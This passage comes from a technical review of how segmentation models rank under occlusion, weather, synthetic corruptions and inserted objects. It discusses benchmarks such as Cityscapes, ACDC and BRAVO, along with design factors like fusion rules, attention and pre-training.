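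| Panoptic FCN | 46.9 | 41.9 | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| Panoptic FPN | 43.8 | 40.2 | 34.5 | 9.3 |
| Panoptic DeepLab | 42.9 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 12.6 |

Only the top two models changed places, and they were almost tied on the "low" photographs. The two best models also lost less than most of the others, so there is no sign here that accurate models are more fragile under ordinary occlusion. However, the three groups contain different photographs, and those with heavy occlusion are probably harder for other reasons too, such as having more and smaller objects.

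mIoU fell much less. Mask2Former scored 60.4%, 61.2% and 58.1% on the three groups, and Mask DINO scored 58.0%, 59.7% and 57.4%. Occlusion seems mainly to make it harder to tell objects apart, which semantic segmentation doesn't require. If a model merges two overlapping chairs into one, its panoptic quality falls, but every pixel still has the label "chair".

The same researchers later graded the 500 Cityscapes validation images by occlusion. *Occlusion-Aware Panoptic Segmentation with Joint Position Embedding and Occlusion-Level Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts 428 of them in the "high" group, 53 in the middle one and 19 in the "low" one. About 86% of the images therefore contain at least one object that is more than half hidden, so high-scoring models must already cope with such objects, which may be why failures in the insertion tests were so rare. But 19 images are too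 few to give a reliable score without occlusion, and the paper doesn't break down its Cityscapes results by occlusion group.

In tests on COCO, adding information about occlusion to Mask2Former raised its overall mIoU from 54.2% to 54.8%. Its score rose from 52.1% to 55.1% on photographs with no occlusion but fell from 50.4% to 49.6% on heavily occluded ones. The fall is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the same addition improved Mask DINO in both groups. Still, Mask2Former's overall score rose without better results on the heavily occluded photographs, which the change was meant to help.

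Rankings may also stay the same up to a certain amount of covering and then change. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), a new method for estimating which way an object faces scored highest of those tested, both on clear images and on objects 20% to 40% hidden. It was within half a point of the best at 40% to 60% but fell behind at 60% to 80%. The methods differed in image resolution and training data, so covering may not be the only cause. The "high" group in COCO-OLAC runs from 50% to 100%, which is too wide a range to show such a change.

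The closest existing resource for real streets may be WildDash, a benchmark that tags photographs with hazards such as a dirty windscreen, overexposure and occlusion. It reports how much mIoU a model loses under each hazard, and *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) uses these figures to compare two versions of one model. The same figures for a range of Cityscapes models would show whether their ranking holds under real occlusion, rather than under pasted objects or artificial snow.

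## Weather, noise and unfamiliar places: comparisons of many models

Most tests of covered or inserted objects compare only a few models. Larger comparisons use images that differ from the training photographs across the whole frame, because of fog, darkness, camera noise or a different country. In many of them, models with higher clean accuracy are also more accurate on these images, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". The 2022 insertion test suggested the opposite. The pattern is clearest when the models differ widely in clean accuracy and the change is mild. It is much weaker at night and among models with similar clean scores.

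### Twelve networks and nineteen alterations

Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested networks trained only on unaltered images. They altered the validation images of Cityscapes, Pascal and ADE20K in 19 ways, including blur, noise, JPEG compression, snow, fog and lens distortion. They applied most alterations at five strengths, producing almost 400,000 test images. On Cityscapes, they compared 12 networks, comprising six versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones and six other designs. All 12 are now several generations old.

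The table gives mIoU. The average covers all 19 alterations, but only the three mildest noise levels, because noise lowered the scores so much.

| Network | Clean | Average, altered | Drop | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCNN | 80.9% | 41.7% | 39.2 | 67.9% | 5.5% |
| PSPNet | 78.8% | 37.2% | 41.6 | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6% | 46.8% | 31.8 | 64.1% | 14.9% |
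| DeepLabv3+, Xception-65 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 32.2 | 63.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 | 77.8% | 46.0% | 31.8 | 57.6% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 | 52.9% | 13.7% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1% | 42.9% | 34.2 | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 36.4 | 55.9% | 6.5% |
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 35.4% | 36.6 | 47.4% | 6.4% |
| DilatedNet | 68.6% | 32.6% | 36.0 | 34.7% | 15.6% |
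| FCN-8s | 66.7% | 29.3% | 37.4 | 37.6% | 6.7% |
| ICNet | 65.9% | 30.5% | 35.4 | 27.3% | 8.4% |

Across all 12 networks, clean mIoU has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average on altered images. Much of this correlation comes from the four weakest networks, which are at the bottom of both rankings. The other eight are within 4.3 points of one another on clean images, and among them the correlation is 0.07. PSPNet, for example, ranks second on clean images but eighth on the altered-image average.

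Kamann and Rother conclude that robustness usually rises with performance. This is a good description of the six versions of DeepLabv3+, which have the same order on clean and altered images. For the other six designs, the answer depends on the measure. Kamann and Rother use two, both based on the error $D = 1 - \text{mIoU}$ at each strength $s$ of an alteration:

$$CD = \frac{\sum_s D_s}{\sum_s D_s^{\text{ref}}} \qquad rCD = \frac{\sum_s \left(D_s - D_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(D_s^{\text{ref}} - D_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\right)}$$

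Corruption degradation (CD) compares a network's errors on altered images with those of a reference network. The relative version (rCD) counts only the errors that the alteration added. With ICNet as the reference, CD mostly falls as clean accuracy rises, but rCD is above 100%. The more accurate networks still made fewer errors on altered images, but they lost more accuracy than ICNet did.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a third measure, average mIoU on altered images divided by clean mIoU, which can change the ranking again. By this measure, DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-50 looks more robust than DilatedNet because it kept 53% of its clean score and DilatedNet kept 47%. DilatedNet looks slightly more robust when judged by the drop in mIoU, which was 36.0 points compared with 36.4.

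The results also depend on the type of alteration. GSCNN was the most accurate of the 12 networks on clean images, in fog and in frost, but the least accurate under Gaussian noise. Across all 12, clean mIoU has a rank correlation of 0.65 with mIoU in fog but only 0.10 with mIoU under Gaussian noise. The fog and noise rankings are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

### A component designed for clean accuracy

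Kamann and Rother also retrained DeepLabv3+ with single components removed or replaced. One replacement was the Dense Prediction Cell, which combines features at several scales. Its designers found it with an automated search for the highest accuracy on clean images. In the Xception-71 version, it raised clean mIoU from 78.6% to 78.8% but lowered mIoU from 14.9% to 7.3% under Gaussian noise, from 40.2% to 32.0% under JPEG compression and from 18.8% to 14.4% in snow. Averaged over all 19 alterations, it lowered mIoU by about 3 points.

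Kamann and Rother suggest that the search overfitted to clean images. Only this component changed, so the comparison is more informative than one between unrelated networks. It supports the worry that designing for a leaderboard can reduce robustness. But the gain in clean accuracy was tiny, and the new component slightly improved results under a few alterations, such as lens distortion.

Another of these experiments is relevant to whether a large receptive field makes a network fragile. Atrous convolutions leave gaps between the pixels that each filter combines, so the filter covers a wider area. Without them, the Xception-71 version scored 77.9% on clean images and only 7.7% under Gaussian noise, so a larger receptive field seems to have helped this network cope with noise. The same may not be true for inserted objects, because noise makes every part of the image less informative, whereas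 an inserted object can add misleading information to an otherwise clear view.

### Newer networks in India and in bad weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Are We on the Right Track?* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tests models on real photographs instead of artificially damaged ones. Its main comparison covers 17 models trained on Cityscapes, from older ResNet-based networks to the transformers of the time. The test images are street scenes from Hyderabad and Bangalore and ACDC photographs taken in bad weather and at night. Newer models have since outperformed these too.

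The newer models' advantage was largest where conditions differed most from Cityscapes. By the paper's normalised measure, the mIoU error (100% minus mIoU) roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC for the newer models and tripled for the ResNet-based ones. The table shows four networks from a supplementary experiment, with calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) in percentage points.

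| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, India | mIoU, ACDC | Calibration error, Cityscapes | Calibration error, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4% | 64.1% | 58.8% | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 0.7 | 19.5 |
| Segmenter | 76.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 0.8 | 18.6 |

Segmenter and ResNet-50 are 0.2 points apart on Cityscapes but almost 16 points apart on ACDC. Segmenter has the lowest clean score of the four models and the highest score in bad conditions. The study therefore supports a link between robustness and newer designs more strongly than a link between robustness and clean accuracy. Newer models are often both more accurate and more robust, but Segmenter is only more robust. Pre-training ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50 on a larger image collection changed their ACDC scores by less than 2 points, so the larger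 collection does not explain the gap.

Confidence estimates did not improve in the same way. On Cityscapes, the four networks' confidence was within 2 points of their accuracy on average, but on ACDC the gap was about 20 points for all four. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's class scores by a single number before softmax to make the model more or less confident. A number chosen on Cityscapes helped little on ACDC, while a small extra network that predicted a separate number for each pixel helped more.

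Whether more accurate models were better at detecting unfamiliar content depended on the task. When de Jorge and colleagues used average confidence to separate whole Cityscapes images from those of India and ACDC, more accurate models did worse, and the small ResNet-18 did best. Mask2Former, which had the highest mIoU on all three datasets, was best at detecting individual unfamiliar objects in the Indian photographs, such as auto-rickshaws. This second task is closer to finding an inserted object, and its results again give no sign that higher accuracy hurts detection.

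### At night, the clean ranking is a poor guide

Loiseau and colleagues questioned whether results for fog, rain, snow and night should be grouped, as de Jorge and colleagues had done. They tested their 40 Cityscapes-trained models on each condition separately and computed Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Cityscapes mIoU correlated at 0.78 with mIoU in real fog. At night, the correlation was below about 0.43, and Loiseau and colleagues concluded that Cityscapes scores do not reliably rank models in that condition.

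Scores on generated images were a better guide to performance at night. Loiseau and colleagues gave an image generator the label maps of Cityscapes photographs and a text prompt ending in "in night" to produce night scenes with the same layouts. The models' scores on these images had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on real night photographs. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. The models therefore differ consistently at night, but little of that difference can be predicted from their Cityscapes scores.

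In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) edited the original photographs using an image editor that followed written instructions such as "change the season to winter with snow". They made eight versions of the 500 validation images: rain, fog, spring, autumn, snow, sun, night and dawn. Reviewers then discarded images in which the editor had changed the layout or produced an implausible result, keeping 93% to 100% of each version. The table gives mIoU for the six tested models, with an average over all eight conditions.

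| Model | Clean | Spring | Sun | Snow | Night | Average, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 82.6% | 74.9% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| DDRNet | 80.0% | 71.9% | 53.5% | 30.2% | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.6% | 69.5% | 42.6% | 22.3% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| SETR | 77.6% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 76.5% | 69.0% | 57.9% | 46.9% | 63.4% | 61.2% |
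| ICNet | 76.3% | 70.6% | 54.7% | 27.0% | 61.2% | 61.0% |

Mask2Former ranks first on both clean and edited images, but every other model changes rank. DDRNet falls from second to fifth and DeepLabV3+ from third to last, while SETR rises from fourth to second. The rank correlation between clean and edited scores is only 0.14, although six models are too few for a precise estimate. The transformers (Mask2Former, SETR and SegFormer) lost 12.8 points on average, compared with 21.4 for the convolutional networks. Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, because the test used the smallest version of SegFormer.

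Some of the lost accuracy probably has little to do with weather. The sunny images lowered mIoU by 23 points on average, more than night (17) or fog (10), although Cityscapes consists of fair-weather photographs. The image editor's colours, textures or hard shadows may have caused this drop. In the snow images, average IoU for terrain, which includes grass, fell from 64.8% to 5.4%. Snow-covered grass was still labelled as terrain, which may explain part of the fall. The test measures sensitivity to the image editor's unfamiliar look as well as to snow or sun.

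### Whether artificial damage predicts real conditions

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that stay accurate on artificially damaged images also stay accurate in real bad weather. They compared 26 combinations of segmentation network and backbone trained on Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to several sizes of InternImage. Each model labelled Cityscapes images altered in 15 artificial ways at medium strength, as well as the real photographs in ACDC.

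| Artificial alteration | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average result across the 15 alterations predicts the models' real scores fairly well. The correlation of 0.76 means that it accounts for about 58% of the variance in those scores. The worst result was a slightly better predictor. Results on artificial snow were also a good predictor, even though it does not look much like real snow.

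Artificial fog and brightness changes failed as proxies for real fog and night. Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, so an alteration's name does not reliably indicate what it tests. Changing brightness was an especially weak substitute for night, which also brings street lamps, headlights and deep shadows.

Agnihotri and colleagues did not test whether clean accuracy would have predicted the real scores just as well. For fog, it might have predicted them better. Loiseau and colleagues found that results on a standard set of artificial alterations had a correlation of 0.70 with results in real fog, compared with 0.78 for results on unaltered Cityscapes images. Tests with artificial fog may therefore rank models less accurately than tests on unaltered images. Artificial fog is an even less certain substitute for occlusion, such as a van parked in front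 of a bus.

### Higher accuracy with less useful uncertainty

One model can be more accurate than another in bad weather and still give poorer warnings of its mistakes. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, found this in semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They compared a leading method, UniMatchV2, with ordinary training on the labelled images alone, using the same DINOv2 backbone for both.

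With an eighth of the Cityscapes labels, UniMatchV2 reached 84.0% mIoU and ordinary training 82.9%. Landgraf and colleagues then measured what share of its wrong pixels each model marked as uncertain, meaning above the image's median uncertainty. About half of all pixels meet this condition by definition, so random uncertainty would mark about 50% of the errors. Ordinary training marked 83.5% and UniMatchV2 only 58.6%. With half of the labels, the two methods were almost tied on mIoU, and UniMatchV2 marked 51.5% of its errors, barely better than chance.

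When Landgraf and colleagues added artificial fog and rain to the Cityscapes images, UniMatchV2 remained more accurate than ordinary training but detected only about 60% of its errors, compared with about 85% for ordinary training. On Pascal, however, both methods detected more than 90% of their errors, and UniMatchV2 had the better combined score for accuracy and reliability. Training on unlabelled images therefore does not always involve this trade-off.

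### Damage that upsets segmentation and damage that upsets driving

A drop in mIoU matters for safety only if it affects how a vehicle behaves. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied the same alterations to a segmentation network and a driving network. They fine-tuned and tested the segmentation network, SegFormer, on computer-rendered streets. The driving network, DAVE-2, predicts steering and throttle directly from the camera image. For each alteration, it drove 10 roads at each of five strengths in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, so each success rate comes from 50 drives.

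| Alteration | Segmentation IoU | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Parts of the image blended together | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Scattered black patches | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Black rectangles | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and dark pixels over the image, severely reduced segmentation accuracy but hardly affected driving. Black patches impaired driving but had little effect on segmentation. Of the 14 alterations that lowered segmentation IoU by 0.02 or less, seven reduced the driving success rate in the Udacity simulator to below 70%. An alteration that barely lowers segmentation accuracy on benchmark images can therefore still impair other software in the car.

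The experiment shows that two networks with different tasks are sensitive to different things. Even the same driving network behaved very differently in the two simulators, as the results for snow show. The experiment can't show how segmentation errors affect driving, because DAVE-2 doesn't use segmentation. To find out whether labelling a truck as a building causes a crash, a tester would need a vehicle that plans its route from those labels.

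Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained SegFormer for one pass on altered images from another rendered scene. IoU rose from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather, from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. Accuracy and robustness both improved, but the extra scene may have helped as much as the alterations did.

### Why these results may not carry over to inserted objects

Fog changes the appearance of almost every pixel but not the arrangement of the street, so a network has to recognise the same bus and cars with less contrast and texture. Inserting a pedestrian in front of the bus alters the arrangement while changing few pixels. The light is still good and the textures are familiar, but the network has to recognise the bus from whatever part remains visible.

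A network that relies more on context could therefore do better in fog but be misled more easily by an object inserted in an unusual place. When fog reduces a vehicle to a grey shape, the road below it and the cars beside it are good evidence of what it is. No study described here has measured both effects in the same set of models, so this remains a possibility.

The errors also differ in size and frequency. Models lost an average of 17.6 points of mIoU on the edited seasons and weather in Cityscape-Adverse, while hardly any runs in the 2022 insertion test lost even one point of pixel accuracy. A comparison in fog ranks models by their performance on typical images, while an insertion test like the 2022 one ranks them by rare failures. One model could easily do better than another on typical images and worse in the rare cases.

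Some evidence suggests the two abilities are related. DDRNet had a higher clean score than the small SegFormer but fell behind it both in Cityscape-Adverse and on the clean pixels beside patches of heavy noise or snow. The same weakness may explain both results, though it may involve strange textures rather than hidden objects.

Other results suggest that the abilities are largely separate. In the BRAVO challenge, model rankings agreed less closely between weather and inserted objects than between kinds of weather, though this was partly due to the scoring. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests, SegFormer lost more than a third of its IoU to noise over the whole image and almost nothing to scattered black patches, but the patches affected fewer pixels, so a smaller loss was to be expected. In Kamann and Rother's results, the ranking in fog barely predicts the ranking under noise, even though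 both alter the whole image and leave every object in place.

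## Other explanations: training data, architecture and scoring

Reliance on context is one possible reason EfficientPS and NVIDIA SemSeg had the most failures in the 2022 insertion test. Differences in training data, output rules or network design could also have caused the extra failures, even if high accuracy does not make a network fragile.

### Familiar photographs

The models had probably trained on most of the photographs that Woodlief and colleagues edited, since about 86% of the 3,475 base images come from the Cityscapes training set. A network usually labels a photograph from its own training set better than a new one. An edit makes the photograph partly new, so the network may lose some of that advantage.

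Suppose two networks both label 96% of an edited image correctly. The first had fitted the original image closely and scored 98% on it, while the second scored 96.5%. The first network's 2-point drop counts as an inconsistency and the second's half-point drop counts as noise, even though the two are equally accurate on the edited image.

No source proposes this explanation for the 2022 result. If it is correct, a model's accuracy should drop more on edited training images than on edited validation images, but Woodlief and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, because a network that has memorised a street may keep labelling it correctly after a small edit. The pasted cars and people came from the same set of photographs, so the models had probably trained on most of them too.

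Familiarity can explain the ranking of the five models only if some of them fitted the photographs more closely than others. Their training data did differ. In *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Attention for Semantic Segmentation*, Tao, Sapra and Catanzaro (2020) describe pre-training the leaderboard version of NVIDIA SemSeg on Mapillary Vistas, then training it on the Cityscapes training and validation images and the 20,000 coarsely labelled ones. The training data for that version included every photograph in the insertion test.

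The public version may not have been trained on the validation images. NVIDIA's code page, *semantic segmentation*, lists its mIoU on those images as 86.92%, close to the 86.3% that Tao and colleagues report from their validation experiments. A network that had trained on the images would probably score much higher. Woodlief and colleagues do not specify which weights they loaded, so the network they tested may differ from the one that scored 85.4% on the leaderboard.

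The same uncertainty affects HRNetV2+OCR. Gitpedia's *HRNet Semantic Segmentation* lists public weights trained only on the training images, with a validation mIoU of 81.6%. If Woodlief and colleagues used those weights and NVIDIA's public ones, the two networks' validation scores differed by about 5 points, compared with 2.1 on the leaderboard. Part of the 5-point gap comes from NVIDIA testing its network at several image scales.

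In *EfficientPS*, Mohan and Valada give conflicting accounts of whether they used the coarse labels. Tao and colleagues cite the work behind SDCNet as an example of training on the coarse images. The model with the highest score was therefore not the only one trained on extra Cityscapes data.

The size of the drops also limits what familiarity can explain. NVIDIA SemSeg scored below 95% on only 42 of the 3,475 photographs. If it was not trained on the 500 validation images, it still labelled at least 458 of them with at least 95% accuracy, so familiarity could add at most 5 points for most photographs. Losing this advantage might cause many moderate drops, but it can't explain a drop of 10 or 20 points.

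NVIDIA SemSeg's training labels might matter more for half-hidden objects. To improve the labels on the coarsely annotated images, Tao and colleagues had an earlier network relabel them. They kept a label only where that network's confidence exceeded 90% and ignored the remaining pixels. Half of the images drawn during training came from this set. Confidence is often low in regions like the visible corner of a truck behind a van, so these images may have taught the network little about half-hidden objects. But the original coarse labels also left large areas blank, and Tao and colleagues did not measure accuracy on hidden objects.

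### How EfficientPS can leave pixels unlabelled

EfficientPS performs panoptic segmentation with two output branches. The semantic branch scores every class at every pixel, like an ordinary segmentation network. The instance branch finds individual objects and gives each one a class, a confidence, a box and a mask. Mohan and Valada combine the two in these steps:

1. Discard every object with a confidence below 0.5.
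2. Where two objects' masks overlap by more than a threshold of 0.5, keep only the more confident object.
3. For each remaining object, combine the instance branch's mask scores with the semantic branch's scores for the same class inside the object's box.
4. Compare the combined scores with those for background classes, such as road and building, and put the winning objects on an empty canvas.
5. Fill the gaps with background classes from the semantic branch, ignoring any background class that covers fewer than 2,048 pixels.

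If $a$ and $b$ are the two branches' scores for a pixel, the combined score in the third step is

$$F = \big(\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)\big)(a + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. Two scores of 2 give a combined score of about 7, while scores of 2 and -2 give 0. Agreement between the branches therefore counts for a lot.

EfficientPS's last step fills gaps only with background classes. If the instance branch misses a truck, the truck's pixels stay empty wherever the semantic branch correctly labels them "truck". Suppose a pasted car hides part of a truck and lowers the instance branch's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45. If the visible part of the truck covers 100,000 pixels, EfficientPS can lose almost 5 points of pixel accuracy that a network using only the semantic branch would keep.

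This fits two of the three failures that Woodlief and colleagues illustrate, the partly unlabelled train and truck. The truck's "building" label probably came from the semantic branch in the last step. The semantic branch may have recognised the truck correctly in the unlabelled part. The third failure, a bus labelled as a train, needs another explanation because EfficientPS found the vehicle but gave it the wrong class.

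The minimum area for background classes matters much less. Each class it removes accounts for at most about 0.1% of the image, so it would have to remove roughly ten at once to cause a one-point drop.

Neither paper proposes that the fusion rules caused the high failure count, and Woodlief and colleagues do not report how many failures involved unlabelled pixels. EfficientPS had 477 inconsistencies, while the other four models averaged 183. The rules would have to account for about 60% of EfficientPS's failures to explain the whole difference, or about half after the rough correction for unrealistic images. Two examples out of three are consistent with either figure but can't establish either one.

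If the rules did cause that many failures, most of the apparent link between rank and fragility would disappear, since EfficientPS accounts for most of it. Its leaderboard score may also not come from the same output, because a team entering the semantic segmentation benchmark could submit the semantic branch's labels, which have no gaps. Gaps are normal in panoptic segmentation, however. *UPSNet*, which presents another panoptic network, describes a standard method that labels each pixel as an object, background or "void".

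An unlabelled truck may also be less dangerous than one labelled as a building, because driving software could treat the unlabelled region as an unknown obstacle.

### Receptive fields and attention

A network's design determines how information from one part of the image reaches another. In a convolutional network, a typical filter combines a 3-by-3 square of neighbouring positions, so each output of the first layer depends on an area 3 pixels wide. A second layer extends that area to 5 pixels, and ten layers extend it to 21, which is still too narrow for a truck hundreds of pixels wide.

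Networks widen their receptive field by shrinking their internal feature maps. If each position stands for 8 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter spans 24 pixels and every further layer adds 16. But a smaller map loses detail at edges and on thin poles. Tao and colleagues describe this trade-off with examples in which a network labels thin posts best when the image is enlarged, and a large area of road best when the image is shrunk, because its receptive field then covers more of the street.

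Global attention avoids the gradual spread. The network divides the image into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. For patch $i$, it computes a weight $w_{ij}$ for every patch $j$, based on how well their descriptions match, and forms a weighted average:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$, and $z_i$ is the new description of patch $i$. A patch on the back of a half-hidden bus can use information from the front of the bus in a single step, however far apart they are. The obstacle does little harm if the weights are larger for the visible parts of the bus, but it can affect patches just as far away if its own weights are larger.

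Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe that attention helped SegFormer beside snow and noise because it could draw on clean areas or spread reliable features across the image. They also blame attention for SegFormer's losses when an attacker optimised a small patch. In their view, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone resisted these attacks better because convolution limits how far a patch's influence can reach.

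If attention spreads errors, the patch should do almost as much damage in a corner as in the centre, and this was largely true of the SegFormers. Convolutional networks were more sensitive to the patch's position, as expected from their limited receptive fields, but the differences were often small. For PSPNet and BiSeNet with ResNet-101, moving the patch from the centre to the bottom left corner reduced the relative loss of accuracy by only about 5 or 6 percentage points. These networks also have components that combine information over large areas, so their difference from transformers is one of degree.

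A patch optimised to mislead a network does much more damage than an ordinary obstacle such as a van. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran up to five attacks on each image, each aimed at pixels that the earlier ones had failed to change. They counted a pixel as lost if any attack changed its label. SegFormer's relative loss rose from about 60% after one attack to about 95% after five. The higher figure combines all five attacks, so no single patch necessarily caused that much damage.

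They also averaged the class scores of a SegFormer and a convolutional network. With 40% of the weight on the convolutional network, the combination kept most of that network's resistance to attacks and made considerably fewer errors inside noisy patches. With suitable weights, it was sometimes more accurate on clean images than either network alone. Averaging can therefore improve both kinds of robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but it requires running two networks.

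The most useful comparison for the 2022 result is between NVIDIA SemSeg and HRNetV2+OCR, the lowest-ranked of the five. Tao and colleagues used HRNet-OCR as the main network in NVIDIA SemSeg, so both models have the OCR component, which relates each pixel to others that may be far away. That component alone can't explain why NVIDIA SemSeg had more failures.

What NVIDIA SemSeg adds is a way of combining predictions from different image sizes. Tao and colleagues call it attention, but it weights image sizes instead of patches. For two sizes, the combined class scores at a pixel are

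$$L = \alpha L_{\text{half}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{full}}$$

where the network chooses the weight $\alpha$ separately for each pixel. Suppose the half-size image gives scores of 2 for bus and 3 for train, while the full-size image gives 4 and 1. A plain average favours bus by 3 to 2. If the network sets $\alpha$ to 0.8, train wins by 2.6 to 2.4.

An inserted object could cause such an error by changing the weights or the predictions they combine, but no one appears to have tested this on the 2022 images. The learned weights helped on ordinary images, raising mIoU from 49.4% with plain averaging to 51.6% in a test on Mapillary Vistas with a smaller network. The two models also differ in pre-training and labels, so the higher failure count can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

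### Pre-training and decoders

Pre-training on a broad image collection may help because the network learns to recognise objects in many settings before it learns patterns specific to Cityscapes. Kerssies and colleagues proposed this explanation for their BRAVO results and tested it fairly directly. They fine-tuned DINOv2 and DeiT III, two transformers of the same small size (ViT-S), with the same linear decoder. DeiT III had been pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes that is much narrower than DINOv2's.

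| Measure | DeiT III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU on altered images | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| Semantic score | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| OOD score | 47.6 | 70.6 |
| Score on inserted-object images | 58.5 | 68.6 |
| Score on real unfamiliar objects | 50.1 | 83.1 |
| Score on light flares | 71.4 | 70.6 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 1.7 | 2.5 |

DINOv2's advantage in mIoU was 21.6 points. Moving from the smallest DINOv2 network to the largest added another 11.1 points, so the type of pre-training mattered more than network size in these experiments. However, DeiT III was slightly better on flares and was better calibrated.

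Part of the gain may come from the training method rather than the breadth of the images, because DINOv2 learned without labels and DeiT III learned from labelled images. A larger collection of images is also not always enough. In De Jorge and colleagues' results, it changed two other networks' scores in bad weather by less than 2 points.

Using DINOv2 instead of Swin-L improved Mask2Former's score slightly on Cityscapes but much more on BRAVO's altered images. Pre-training could help explain why the gains differed. If better pre-training caused most of that difference, the clean Cityscapes scores showed only a small part of its benefit.

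Training data explains the 2022 result less well. NVIDIA SemSeg had extra pre-training on Mapillary Vistas, yet it had more failures than HRNetV2+OCR. Mapillary Vistas has more varied street scenes than Cityscapes but is far less varied than the images used for DINOv2. Other differences between NVIDIA SemSeg and HRNetV2+OCR could also have outweighed any benefit from the extra pre-training.

Complex decoders might have the opposite effect if they overfit to the training images, which is partly why Kerssies and colleagues chose a linear decoder. But Mask2Former had a slightly higher mIoU than the linear decoder on the altered images, so overfitting doesn't seem to have made its labels less accurate in new conditions. Its weakness was confidence on ordinary pixels, and overfitting is only one possible cause of that.

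Another possible cause is the way Mask2Former computes confidence. For each class $c$ at a pixel, it adds up the contributions of all its masks:

$$P_c = \sum_n m_n \, p_{n,c}$$

where $m_n$ is how strongly mask $n$ covers the pixel and $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the mask belongs to class $c$. Suppose one mask covers an entire bus with a strength of 0.95 and gives probabilities of 0.55 for train and 0.40 for bus. Every pixel on the bus gets the wrong label, with a confidence of about 0.52. A linear decoder scores each position separately, so it can get part of the bus right.

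Mask-based decoders may make fewer but larger errors when something hides part of a vehicle. EfficientPS has a similar weakness because it keeps or discards whole objects. Kerssies and colleagues do not report the size of individual errors, so their results can't be used to test this idea. They also used Mask2Former's confidence scores without adjusting them, and a simple correction might have improved them.

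### Tuning to the leaderboard

Research groups try many versions of a model and submit the best, so some of a winning margin may be luck. Suppose a group trains 20 versions with the same true accuracy, and their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best will score almost 0.6 points above its true accuracy, which is about the gap between first and ninth place on the current leaderboard.

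Cityscapes limits tuning to the benchmark by withholding the test labels, but developers can still make many choices using the validation images. Tao and colleagues' best version scored 86.3% on validation images and 85.1% on test images, even though the test version had also trained on the validation images, which should have helped it. Tuning to the validation images would produce such a gap, but the test cities may also be harder.

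Entries can also gain from training on more images of the same kind. According to Cityscapes' description of Dilation10, its developers did not retrain it on the validation images, whereas NVIDIA SemSeg's developers did train on them. In Tao and colleagues' validation experiments, the new labels for the coarse images raised mIoU by 1.1 points and the new way of combining image sizes raised it by 0.5, so more of the improvement came from Cityscapes data than from network design. Training on more of this data may help a network segment half-hidden vehicles, but it may also fit the network to the characteristics of one camera and a few dozen cities.

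Some of the progress clearly carried over to streets outside Cityscapes. NVIDIA SemSeg's design also led on the validation images of Mapillary Vistas, a larger and more varied dataset, scoring 61.1% against 58.7% for the next best method. A design that suited only Cityscapes would be unlikely to do so well there.

The most direct evidence that tuning can reduce robustness is Kamann and Rother's experiment with the Dense Prediction Cell, which slightly raised accuracy on clean images but lowered average accuracy on altered ones. EfficientPS, the model with the most failures, has a version of this component in its semantic branch. This suggests a link, but Kamann and Rother tested noise, blur and weather in a different network, and nobody appears to have repeated the insertion test on EfficientPS without the component.

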